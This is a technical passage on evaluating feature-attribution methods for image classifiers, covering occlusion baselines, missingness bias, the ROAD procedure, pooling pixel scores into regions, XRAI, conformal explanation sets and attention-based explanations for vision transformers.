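This bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours. LIME switches regions off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions under two different colours agreed little more than random selections would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because its regions were removed by dropping tokens, which uses no fill colour.

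In their next, more informative test, they removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, its own map did about as well as a random ranking, a map from the transformer, or a map from a second ResNet trained with a different random seed. On the transformer, its own map clearly did best. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half their patches blacked out fixed this, but the resulting maps explain the retrained network, not the original.

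Mean colour, random colours and noise gave much the same results as black. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias without eliminating it.

The main comparison changed both the network and the removal method. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both networks, the transformer still had much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping its tokens instead reduced the bias further. Missingness bias also depends on training, even among convolutional networks with the same architecture. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet-50s. The one whose training included heavy image augmentation still confidently predicted the right class when the mean colour covered much of the picture.

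Later evidence on transformers is mixed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more images that a transformer classifies correctly with tokens dropped but a ResNet-50 misclassifies when masked. But *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan where a transformer's prediction changes from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant tissue, although the tumour stays visible.

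They measure the bias by comparing $q_k$, the share of intact pictures that the network assigns to class k, with $p_k$, the share of masked ones:

$$D=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

If the network classifies half the intact scans and 90% of the masked ones as "healthy", D is 0.37. On one of the three sets of medical images, D was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 when the transformer's attention skipped the removed patches, and 0.097 with patches of the mean colour. A linear correction of the network's logits reduced D to 0.009. The correction needs no access to the network's internals, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

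A low D doesn't guarantee a good map. Covering tumours should make more scans look healthy, so part of the shift toward healthy predictions is legitimate. The correction learns to reproduce the intact image's class even when the mask hides the evidence for it. Still, on the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the original prediction better after the correction.

### How the unit changes the problem

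Single pixels are easy to recover from their neighbours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, so one neighbour accounts for about 79% of a pixel's variance. Interpolating a missing pixel therefore removes almost no information, while blacking it out mostly tests how the network responds to a dot. Gener ative models don't help at this scale either. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills whole patches because scattered single-pixel holes are unlike its diffusion model's training data.

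Blücher and colleagues measured how the fill interacts with larger units. They replaced randomly chosen superpixels, from none to all, and averaged the probability of the original class over that range. The choice of fill affected this average most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the regions' shape. For the same removed area, plain colours preserved more of the prediction when the regions were few and large, while interpolation and infill preserved more when the regions were small, since small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

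They interpret a high average as a sign that the network's outputs on altered pictures are reliable. Picard and colleagues interpret low class scores as a sign that the fill has removed information. These readings conflict, so infill that repaints the husky's snow would look reliable by the first standard and ineffective by the second. Picard and colleagues found that, among the standard fills they tested, those that removed more information also took the pictures further from the training data. They propose an image optimised to bring the activations just before a network's final layer to zero, which gave a better compromise but must be optimised separately for each network.

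Filling an object-shaped region can leave the object recognizable, because a grey cut-out of a giraffe still has a giraffe's outline. Blücher and colleagues found that plain fills preserved more of the prediction when the regions came from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, and they suggest that the outlines still reveal information about the object. RISE fades its masks at the edges, and Pihlgren and Främling extended this to superpixels, but fading softens the outline without removing it.

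### Leakage through the mask and the ROAD procedure

The silhouettes of removed regions can also spoil tests of explanations. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the top-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply.

Rong and colleagues give an example in which this fails. The task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good explanation marks the object. Removing the object leaves a hole on the same side, so the new network can still score perfectly, which makes the good explanation look useless.

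Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the filled picture. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split the outcome of the test into three terms:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels the second to the extent that the filled picture hides the mask. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit. A grey fill exposes the mask completely, so the third term is zero and the test result is one bit. A fill that hid the mask completely would make the third term one bit and the total zero.

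In a test of how much real masks reveal, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), has four steps:

1. Write each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one.
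2. Solve these equations together, since some neighbours may also be missing.
3. Add slight noise, so that a network can't learn to spot exact averages.
4. Run the original network, without retraining, and record its accuracy as more pixels go.

Suppose the left half of a picture has brightness 60 and the right half 120, and two adjacent pixels are missing, p just left of the boundary and q just right of it. Their filled-in values satisfy $p=60+q/6$ and $q=90+p/6$, which gives about 77 for p and 103 for q. The fill blends in but softens the edge, because the two values are closer together than 60 and 120.

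Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with ROAD's fill. Under ROAD's fill, the rankings with and without retraining were also similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

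ROAD reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing an attribution map, or replacing each score with the highest one nearby, usually improved its ROAD result. Neither operation uses the network, so the gain must come from the geometry of the mask. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD's fill works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. With large superpixels, the interpolated area can also be so smooth that its outline becomes visible again.

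### The baseline can pick the winner

Blücher and colleagues tested several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet pictures with 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four numbers of regions and two networks. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most influential regions were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first. A researcher could therefore look for a set-up that favours a particular method.

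They then subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second, which cancels any level the two curves share. With this measure, called the symmetric relevance gain, only seven rankings remained, and they differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. Picard and colleagues tested the measure with ten baselines and a wider set of methods and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the different result to baselines that remove more information, which the earlier test did not include.

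Picard and colleagues also show that the problem affects linear models. With a zero baseline, the best deletion order follows $w_i x_i$, which favours occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change in output is $w_i/2$. This is positive for positive weights, so the inputs with the most negative weights should be removed first. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are optimal in this case, which gets the sign wrong. Their broader point holds, because the best order no longer depends on $x_i$.

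### Should the replacement fit the rest of the picture?

The options differ in whether the visible content influences the replacement. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, the value function averages the classifier's output over possible contents of the missing region:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,f(x_S,z).$$

Conditional removal draws the replacement z from content that plausibly appears with $x_S$, the part of the image that is kept. Unconditional removal draws z from other images regardless of $x_S$, or uses a fixed baseline.

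Suppose half the pictures in a collection show a husky on snow and the rest show neither. Classifier A outputs 1 for snow, and classifier B outputs 1 for a dog. For a picture with both, the Shapley values are:

| Removal | Classifier | Snow | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, from other images | A | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unconditional, from other images | B | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
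| Conditional | B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Unconditional removal reflects the model more accurately. It shows that model A doesn't use the dog, which a developer needs to know because A may misclassify a husky photographed on grass. Conditional removal assigns importance to the dog because its presence implies snow.

The case for conditional removal is that A and B give identical answers for every picture in the collection and differ only on combinations that never occur there, where a network's output may be arbitrary. Lin and colleagues prove that, under conditional removal, two models' values of v(S) can differ by no more than the models' largest disagreement on realistic inputs, whereas under unconditional removal the limit is their largest disagreement on any input. Unconditional removal therefore lets someone build a model that uses a sensitive feature on real data but behaves differently on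 the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so that the scores don't show its use of the feature.

Lin and colleagues show that conditional removal can make scores change faster when the input changes slightly, because a small change in the visible part may alter what plausibly belongs in the gap. Conditional removal also needs a model of the distribution of the missing pixels given the visible ones, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes of prediction difference analysis, a conditional form of occlusion. For photographs, this model is only an approximation, and its errors affect the scores.

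Unconditional removal is better for finding shortcuts, provided that missingness bias doesn't obscure the result. Conditional removal is suited to finding which parts of an image carry information about the class. Dropping tokens is neither conditional nor unconditional removal, though Blücher and colleagues found that it affected a transformer's predictions in much the same way as diffusion infill.

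### Using two unlike baselines

No baseline is right for every purpose, so it helps to score each picture with two that fail in different ways. The dataset's mean colour and neighbour interpolation are a suitable pair that needs little compute, though infill is a better choice than interpolation for large regions. Black and dark grey would be a poor pair because black objects score low with both. The same rule applies to spectral bands.

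The runs for the two baselines should use the same units and the same random orders. Repeating one of them with new random orders shows how much the scores vary from sampling alone. The report should give v(∅) for each baseline and identify the units whose sign or place among the top scores changes more between baselines than it does from sampling alone.

Suppose six of the ten highest-scoring patches, out of 196, are the same under both baselines. Two random selections of ten would share about half a patch on average, so this agreement is substantial. The report can present those six as important under both baselines and mark the other eight, four from each map, as dependent on the baseline.

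## Pixel scores and how to pool them into regions

Gradient methods are much faster than removal methods because they avoid the many classifier runs that removal requires. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), explaining 100 ImageNet pictures took 626 seconds with RISE and 0.78 seconds with plain gradients.

### Maps from gradients

The plain gradient for pixel value $x_i$ is $g_i=\partial f_y/\partial x_i$. If it equals 2, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network computes these derivatives for all pixel values. They measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a pixel.

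Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, giving $x_i g_i$. For a linear classifier this is $w_i x_i$, the pixel's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if zero means black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying by the image can also copy its edges into the map, making the map look sharper without adding information about the network.

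SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fades the picture in from a baseline b and averages the gradient along the way:

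$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_y\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Their one-variable example is $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, or saturates. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x=0$. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The integrated gradient is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in output. SmoothGrad barely helps. With σ = 0.4, or 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below $x=1$, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

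Integrated gradients add up to $f_y(x)-f_y(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to this difference and using more steps if they don't.

Integrated gradients scores can still differ from Shapley values. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path, so integrated gradients assign it the entire output of 1. The Shapley value of each input is 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

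### Why the maps look speckled

Gradient maps often show isolated bright dots on both the object and the background. Even a small ripple in the classifier's output can cause them. For example, the function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y=x$, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows more generally that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation, and that averaging over perturbed inputs suppresses it.

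Real networks have such ripples. Smilkov and colleagues moved a picture in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every step correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel changed sharply.

There are two main accounts of where the ripples come from. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute them to ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, which creates kinks in the network's output. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. Replacing ReLU with a smooth version cut the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient map from 0.390 to 0.202, in their units. SmoothGrad cut it to 0.286 on the ReLU network, but they argue that it did so by explaining a smoother network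 than the real one.

Muzellec and colleagues instead blame max-pooling and striding, two ways in which networks shrink their feature maps. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the gradient flows back only to that position and leaves a checkerboard. An untrained ResNet-50 had the same pattern, and average-pooling reduced it. They then filtered the fine detail out of the gradients and measured insertion AUC minus deletion AUC:

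| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| RISE, for comparison | 0.41 | – |

They chose the filter's strength to maximise this same measure, though on other pictures, so some of the gain comes from tuning. The filtered gradient also predicted the effect of small changes to the picture almost as well as the full gradient, which is a better argument for filtering.

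Accounts of the speckle in gradient maps differ on whether filtering it out discards real information. Max-pooling is as much a part of the network as ReLU, and the gradient is the network's exact derivative, so the speckle correctly describes the response to infinitesimal changes. However, it poorly predicts the response to changes large enough to see. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

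Integrated gradients smooth the ripples only along one path. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) tested them on artificial two-pixel classifiers whose output peaks when both pixels equal 127 and takes random lower values elsewhere. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, depending on the random values along the path. The sum of the two scores was reliable because completeness fixes it.

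### Pooling rules

Pooling turns the pixel scores in a region into one number. Region A below has three pixels with scores of +3, −3 and +1, and region B has 100 pixels that each score +0.05.

| Rule | A | B | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 5 | How much of the output does the region account for? |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 5 | How much evidence is there, for and against together? |
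| Mean | 0.33 | 0.05 | Where is the support densest? |
| Mean absolute value | 2.33 | 0.05 | Where is the map strongest, whatever the sign? |
| Maximum | 3 | 0.05 | Does the region contain any strong pixel? |

Only the signed sum preserves the total. If the regions cover the picture without overlapping and the pixel scores are complete, the region scores also add up to $f_y(x)-f_y(b)$. Overlapping regions count shared pixels more than once. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) faced this problem in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, where some genes belong to several biological pathways, and rescaled the pathway sums to remove the excess.

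The signed sum also hides the mix of positive and negative scores within a region. In a retinal scan, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their rims. These could cancel out when added, making a lesion look irrelevant. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) mentions pooling the positive and negative scores separately, which would give +4 and −3 for region A.

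Both kinds of sum favour large regions, but noise also inflates the absolute sum. Suppose a lawn covers 10,000 pixels whose scores are independent noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their signed sum will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, while their absolute sum will be about 8. A small object with a real contribution of 1 would therefore rank far below the lawn by absolute sum.

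Averaging pixel scores within a region, instead of summing them, stops large regions from ranking higher just because they contain more pixels. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within named segments. In its test with deliberately watermarked pictures, the mean was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for manes and 0.0013 for hooves. With sums, a mane three times the size of the watermark would have ranked above it, and the model's reliance on the watermark would have been harder to spot.

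Taking the maximum is the pooling rule most sensitive to outliers. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, and they capped values at the 99th percentile to keep the rest of the map visible. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) considers the maximum for brain data, where a few neurons may carry all the useful information, but rejects it because of outliers and requires a plain sum.

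For plain gradients, the signed sum is only the rate at which the model's score changes if every value in the region rises by the same amount. The sign often depends on contrast. For example, gradients tend to be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. Absolute values are therefore a reasonable choice for photographs, as Smilkov and colleagues found on ImageNet. The same rules apply to combining a pixel's three colour values into one score, which is also pooling.

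### Pooled scores and region scores

The signed sum of a region's pixel Shapley values generally differs from the Shapley value the region would get as a single unit. *groupShapley* (2021) calls the sum "post-grouped" to distinguish it from the region's own value. In the earlier example of the dog on the lawn, the scores for the head and body summed to 0.60, but the undivided dog got 0.65.

Interactions across the region's border cause the gap. Suppose part of the class score, worth d, appears only when k pixels in one region and m pixels in another are all present. Each pixel gets an equal share, so pooling gives the first region

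$$\frac{k}{k+m}\,d,$$

whereas two regions scored as units get d/2 each. If the interaction needs 300 pixels of the dog and 100 of its collar, pooling gives the dog 75% and the collar 25%. The two answers agree if k = m, or if the interaction lies entirely inside one region.

Scoring a region as a unit also requires deciding how to treat the rest of the picture. One definition in *Group Vitality Indices* (2026) merges a single group and leaves all other players separate, while groupShapley compares groups with groups.

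With integrated gradients, by contrast, the signed sum of a region's pixel scores is exactly the score that the method would assign to the region as a unit. This follows from the chain rule when a single variable fades in the whole region. But the sum isn't the region's Shapley value. If the output is the product of all 400 pixel values in the example, each running from 0 to 1, integrated gradients still give the dog 75%.

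### XRAI

XRAI ranks regions by pooled integrated gradients. It works as follows:

1. Segment the picture six times, from fine to coarse, discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels so that they include their own edges. The segments overlap heavily.
2. Compute integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline and combine them, so that neither dark nor bright pixels lose credit automatically.
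3. For each segment, add up the scores of the pixels not yet selected and divide by their number.
4. Select the segment with the highest result and repeat step 3 until the selection covers the picture. The order of selection is the ranking.

Suppose a bird's head covers 400 pixels with a total score of 0.2, and a larger segment covers the whole bird, 2,000 pixels with a total of 0.5. The head averages 0.0005 per pixel and the whole bird 0.00025, so the head is selected first. The bird's other 1,600 pixels average about 0.00019, and this average determines how the larger segment ranks against the background. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that their reported results used a variant that pools over the segment and the existing selection together.

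To test the ranking, they started from a blurred picture, restored regions in ranked order, and plotted the classifier's performance against the picture's compressed file size. They used file size instead of restored area because a few scattered edge pixels can carry more information than a smooth patch. The table gives the areas under these curves, with performance measured by accuracy or by class probability relative to the original picture.

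| Method | ResNet-50, probability | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |

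XRAI does far better than the pixel scores it pools, but only about as well as Grad-CAM. Part of its advantage may come from restoring whole, natural-looking regions, since an edge detector, which ignores the network, beat black-baseline integrated gradients on ResNet-50 accuracy. *Learn to Rank* (2026) later reported that integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM, with a deletion AUC of 0.156 against 0.254 and an insertion AUC of 0.506 against 0.456. Which of these two methods scores better therefore depends on the test and the network.

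XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM was clearer in matching object outlines, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.742, but that measures agreement with people.

### Conformal explanation sets

A ranking doesn't include a cut-off. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) sets one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to control an error rate. The user picks an attribution method and a tolerated error rate ε, such as 5%.

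1. Score the pixels of a set of calibration pictures.
2. For each picture i, find the highest threshold $\sigma_i$ at which the pixels scoring at least $\sigma_i$ are enough to preserve the predicted class, with all others at the baseline.
3. Choose a common threshold $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that about a fraction 1 − ε of the $\sigma_i$ reach or exceed.
4. In a new picture, keep every pixel that scores at least $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

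Nobody has to mark the right explanation by hand. Step 2 finds the smallest sufficient set among those that follow the ranking, so a different ranking might allow a smaller sufficient set.

The superpixel version pools by counting, keeping a superpixel if enough of its pixels pass the threshold. The published code requires 100 pixels by default, which makes it easier for large superpixels to qualify.

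If the calibration and new pictures are drawn independently from the same distribution, the theorem guarantees that the probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the predicted class is at most ε. This error rate is an average over pictures, so it can be higher for a particular class, and the guarantee applies only to the chosen baseline. The predicted class is the one the network chose, even if it is incorrect.

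The theorem also doesn't ensure that the kept pixels reproduce the prediction. Suppose the top 10% of pixels give "springer", but the top 30% give "spaniel". A common threshold that keeps 30% includes the sufficient 10% but still changes the class. The formula has a small error too. With 99 calibration pictures and ε = 5%, it allows a 6% chance that a new picture needs a lower threshold. With the 936 or more pictures that Alkhatib and Lowry used, the excess is at most about 0.1 percentage points.

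They measured how often the kept part preserved the prediction of a ResNet-50. These are the results at a nominal 95% for FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly:

| Dataset | Pixels: share kept | Pixels: prediction preserved | Superpixels: share kept | Superpixels: prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 30% | 86.9% | 24% | 93.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 19% | 88.7% | 36% | 94.9% |
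| Imagenette | 37% | 84.8% | 37% | 96.0% |
| Flowers 102 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 95% | 92.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 82% | 87.6% | 57% | 90.5% |

Superpixels usually come closer to 95%, but they still fall short on four of the five datasets. It is fairer to compare sizes when preservation rates are similar. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, superpixels at a nominal 85% preserved 90.1% of predictions with 23% of the picture, which is clearly better than pixels. On Dogs and Cats, the same setting preserved 90.3% with 20% of the picture, about the same as pixels.

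A poor ranking can meet the target if the set includes almost the whole image. The KernelSHAP sets covered about 95% of the image on average, so they explain very little.

### When to keep pixel resolution

Pixel scores are the better choice when the evidence is smaller than any sensible region. In the retinal scan, the difference in scores between a lesion's rim and its interior suggested that the network responded to the boundary. A single score for the whole lesion couldn't have shown this.

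Thin structures have the same problem. A crack one pixel wide and 100 pixels long fills a tenth of a 1,000-pixel superpixel, so the superpixel's score can't distinguish the crack from the metal around it. XRAI's widening step would turn a segment that traced the crack into a band about 11 pixels wide, and its size limit removes defects smaller than 20 pixels.

When the evidence is fine texture, smoothing can remove it along with the speckle. It helps to compare maps at several noise levels, including zero, and then alter the suspected texture or defect to see whether the class score changes.

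## Patches: fixed grids and the tokens of vision transformers

The simplest patch score comes from occlusion with a sliding square:

1. Record the class score of the intact picture.
2. Cover a square p pixels wide with the baseline and record how far the score falls.
3. Move the square by s pixels, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole picture.
4. Give each pixel the average fall over all the squares that covered it.

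For a picture 224 pixels wide, this takes

$$\left(\left\lfloor\frac{224-p}{s}\right\rfloor+1\right)^2$$

runs of the classifier, plus one for the intact picture. A 16-pixel square needs 196 runs with a stride of 16 and 729 with a stride of 8. A 64-pixel square with a stride of 64 needs only nine, but it never reaches the last 32 rows and columns.

Hiding a square much smaller than the object has the same weakness as hiding a single pixel, because the classifier may still recognize the object from the rest of it. A square 64 pixels wide covers 8% of the picture, so it may hide a small object together with much of its surroundings.

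### Grid alignment

The cell boundaries of a fixed grid do not depend on where objects lie. If a 16 by 16 pixel object, such as a distant traffic light, is centred on a point where four 16 by 16 cells meet, each cell contains an 8 by 8 quarter of it. Moving the grid 8 pixels across and 8 down puts the whole object in one cell.

The scores depend on how much of the object the classifier needs. If the output is 1 with the whole object and 0 without it, and nothing else matters, they are:

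| Classifier's response | Occlusion, each of four patches | Shapley, each of four patches | Either method, one patch after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any quarter is enough | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Output proportional to visible area | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Needs all four quarters | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Even exact Shapley values can therefore rank the patches misleadingly. A background patch with a Shapley value of 0.3 would rank above every piece of the object on the first grid but below the whole object on the second.

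If the object's position is random, it fits exactly into one cell 1 time in 256 and touches four cells 88% of the time. On average, the cell with the largest piece contains 56% of the object.

A smaller stride helps because the best square always covers at least 56% of the object with a stride of 8, but may cover only 25% with a stride of 16. However, averaging the overlapping squares also gives a score to pixels around the object that the classifier doesn't use. If the output is proportional to the object's visible area and one square fits the object exactly, the object's pixels score 0.56 and an 8-pixel strip along each side scores 0.19. Scoring the picture on two separate grids, 8 pixels apart, avoids the averaging and shows which patches' ranks depend on the grid's position.

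### Patches as tokens

For a convolutional network, the analyst chooses the grid. A vision transformer has its own. It turns the numbers in patch i, $x_i$, into a token

$$z_i=Ex_i+p_i,$$

where E is a learned matrix and $p_i$ a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. All later layers work with tokens, so a patch is the smallest part of the picture that someone can remove from the network's computation without inventing a replacement. The alignment problem remains, and moving the grid is no longer harmless. Shifting the picture by 8 pixels gives the network different tokens, and possibly a different prediction.

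Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V contain these vectors, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, then

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O=AV.$$

Each row of A contains positive weights that sum to 1, so each token receives a weighted average of all the values. A layer has several such mechanisms, called heads, and adds their combined output to the original token. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which does not correspond to any patch and whose final state determines the prediction.

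### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows the weights back from the class token to the patches. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, write out the recursion. Average the heads of layer l to get $A^l$, add the identity matrix I to represent the old token, and rescale each row to sum to 1:

$$T^l=\tfrac12\,(A^l+I),\qquad R^l=T^lR^{l-1},\qquad R^0=I.$$

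The score of patch j is the entry for j in the class token's row after the last layer.

A small example has two patches, a and b, a class token and two layers. In the first layer, a attends only to b, while b and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to a. After the first layer, half of a's content comes from b, so rollout gives each patch a weight of 0.25 and the class token keeps 0.5. The last layer's attention alone would give a all the weight.

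Rollout tracks where information could have come from, but attention weights don't measure how much each patch contributes to the class score. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.9 and patch B a weight of 0.1. At full weight, A's value vector would raise the class score by 0.1 and B's would raise it by 5. A therefore contributes 0.09 and B contributes 0.50, even though A has the higher attention weight. If B's effect were −5, it would lower the class score, but its attention weight would still be positive.

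Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that attention is also not tied to a particular class. Rollout therefore gives the same map for "dog" and "tennis ball". Attention leaves out the network's other components as well.

### Adding the class to attention

Two methods from 2026 make the explanation specific to a class. Jo and colleagues compute a Grad-CAM score for each patch and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The class token's score is always 1. They then multiply the entry of $A^l+I$ that links tokens i and j by the product of the two tokens' scores, $d_id_j$. Finally, they rescale the rows and continue as in rollout.

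They argue that this product favours links between two relevant tokens. But $d_i$ multiplies every entry in row i, so rescaling the row cancels it:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{(A_{ij}+I_{ij})\,d_j}{\sum_k(A_{ik}+I_{ik})\,d_k}.$$

Only the score of the token that supplies the information matters. A patch with a Grad-CAM score of zero also ends with a final score of zero, however much attention it receives.

The table gives deletion and insertion AUCs on 800 ImageNet images, four from each of 200 classes. Attribution Rollout is an earlier variant that adds attribution signals to the recursion.

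| Network, smallest to largest | Rollout | Attribution Rollout | Decision-aware propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.187 / 0.533 | 0.112 / 0.619 | 0.200 / 0.510 |
| ViT-S | 0.327 / 0.583 | 0.205 / 0.692 | 0.209 / 0.696 |
| ViT-B | 0.397 / 0.654 | 0.269 / 0.738 | 0.249 / 0.755 |
| ViT-L | 0.564 / 0.694 | 0.436 / 0.751 | 0.398 / 0.798 |

Decision-aware propagation beats plain rollout on three of the four networks but does worse on the smallest. Its lead over Attribution Rollout is clear only on ViT-L. Jo and colleagues suggest that small networks have less reliable attention patterns.

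Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, present BiCAM, which keeps evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. For patch j it computes

$$m_j=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\alpha^{l}_{hj}\,\bigl(V^{l}_{hj}\cdot w^{l}_{h}\bigr),$$

where α is the class token's attention to the patch in head h of layer l, V is the patch's value vector, and w is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives. This is the calculation that gave 0.09 and 0.50 above, with a gradient supplying the effect of each value. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM marks the elephant as evidence for "tusker" and the zebra as evidence against it, and the signs switch for "zebra".

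Su and Luo compared methods by the symmetric relevance gain, which combines the two orders of removal. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, compared with 0.369 for an earlier method that weights attention by gradients and 0.269 for rollout. The negative half of the map is less convincing. Its IoU with competing objects was 0.26 on VOC and only 0.11 on COCO, two collections of scenes with several objects.

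BiCAM's settings also favour maps that match human outlines. It uses the last eight of 12 layers, which gave an IoU of 0.370 on VOC, against 0.284 for all 12. But using all 12 layers gave the better removal result, 0.475 against 0.463. Because a negative score comes from a gradient, testing whether the zebra lowers the model's score for "tusker" requires removing the zebra and checking whether that score rises.

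### Relevance propagation through attention

AttnLRP applies relevance propagation to every layer, including the ones that rollout leaves out. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, each output's relevance returns to the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Attention needs three further rules:

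- In the product AV, each term multiplies an attention weight by a value. The term's relevance is split equally between the two factors. In the earlier example, b's term of 0.50 sends 0.25 to the value and 0.25 to the attention weight.
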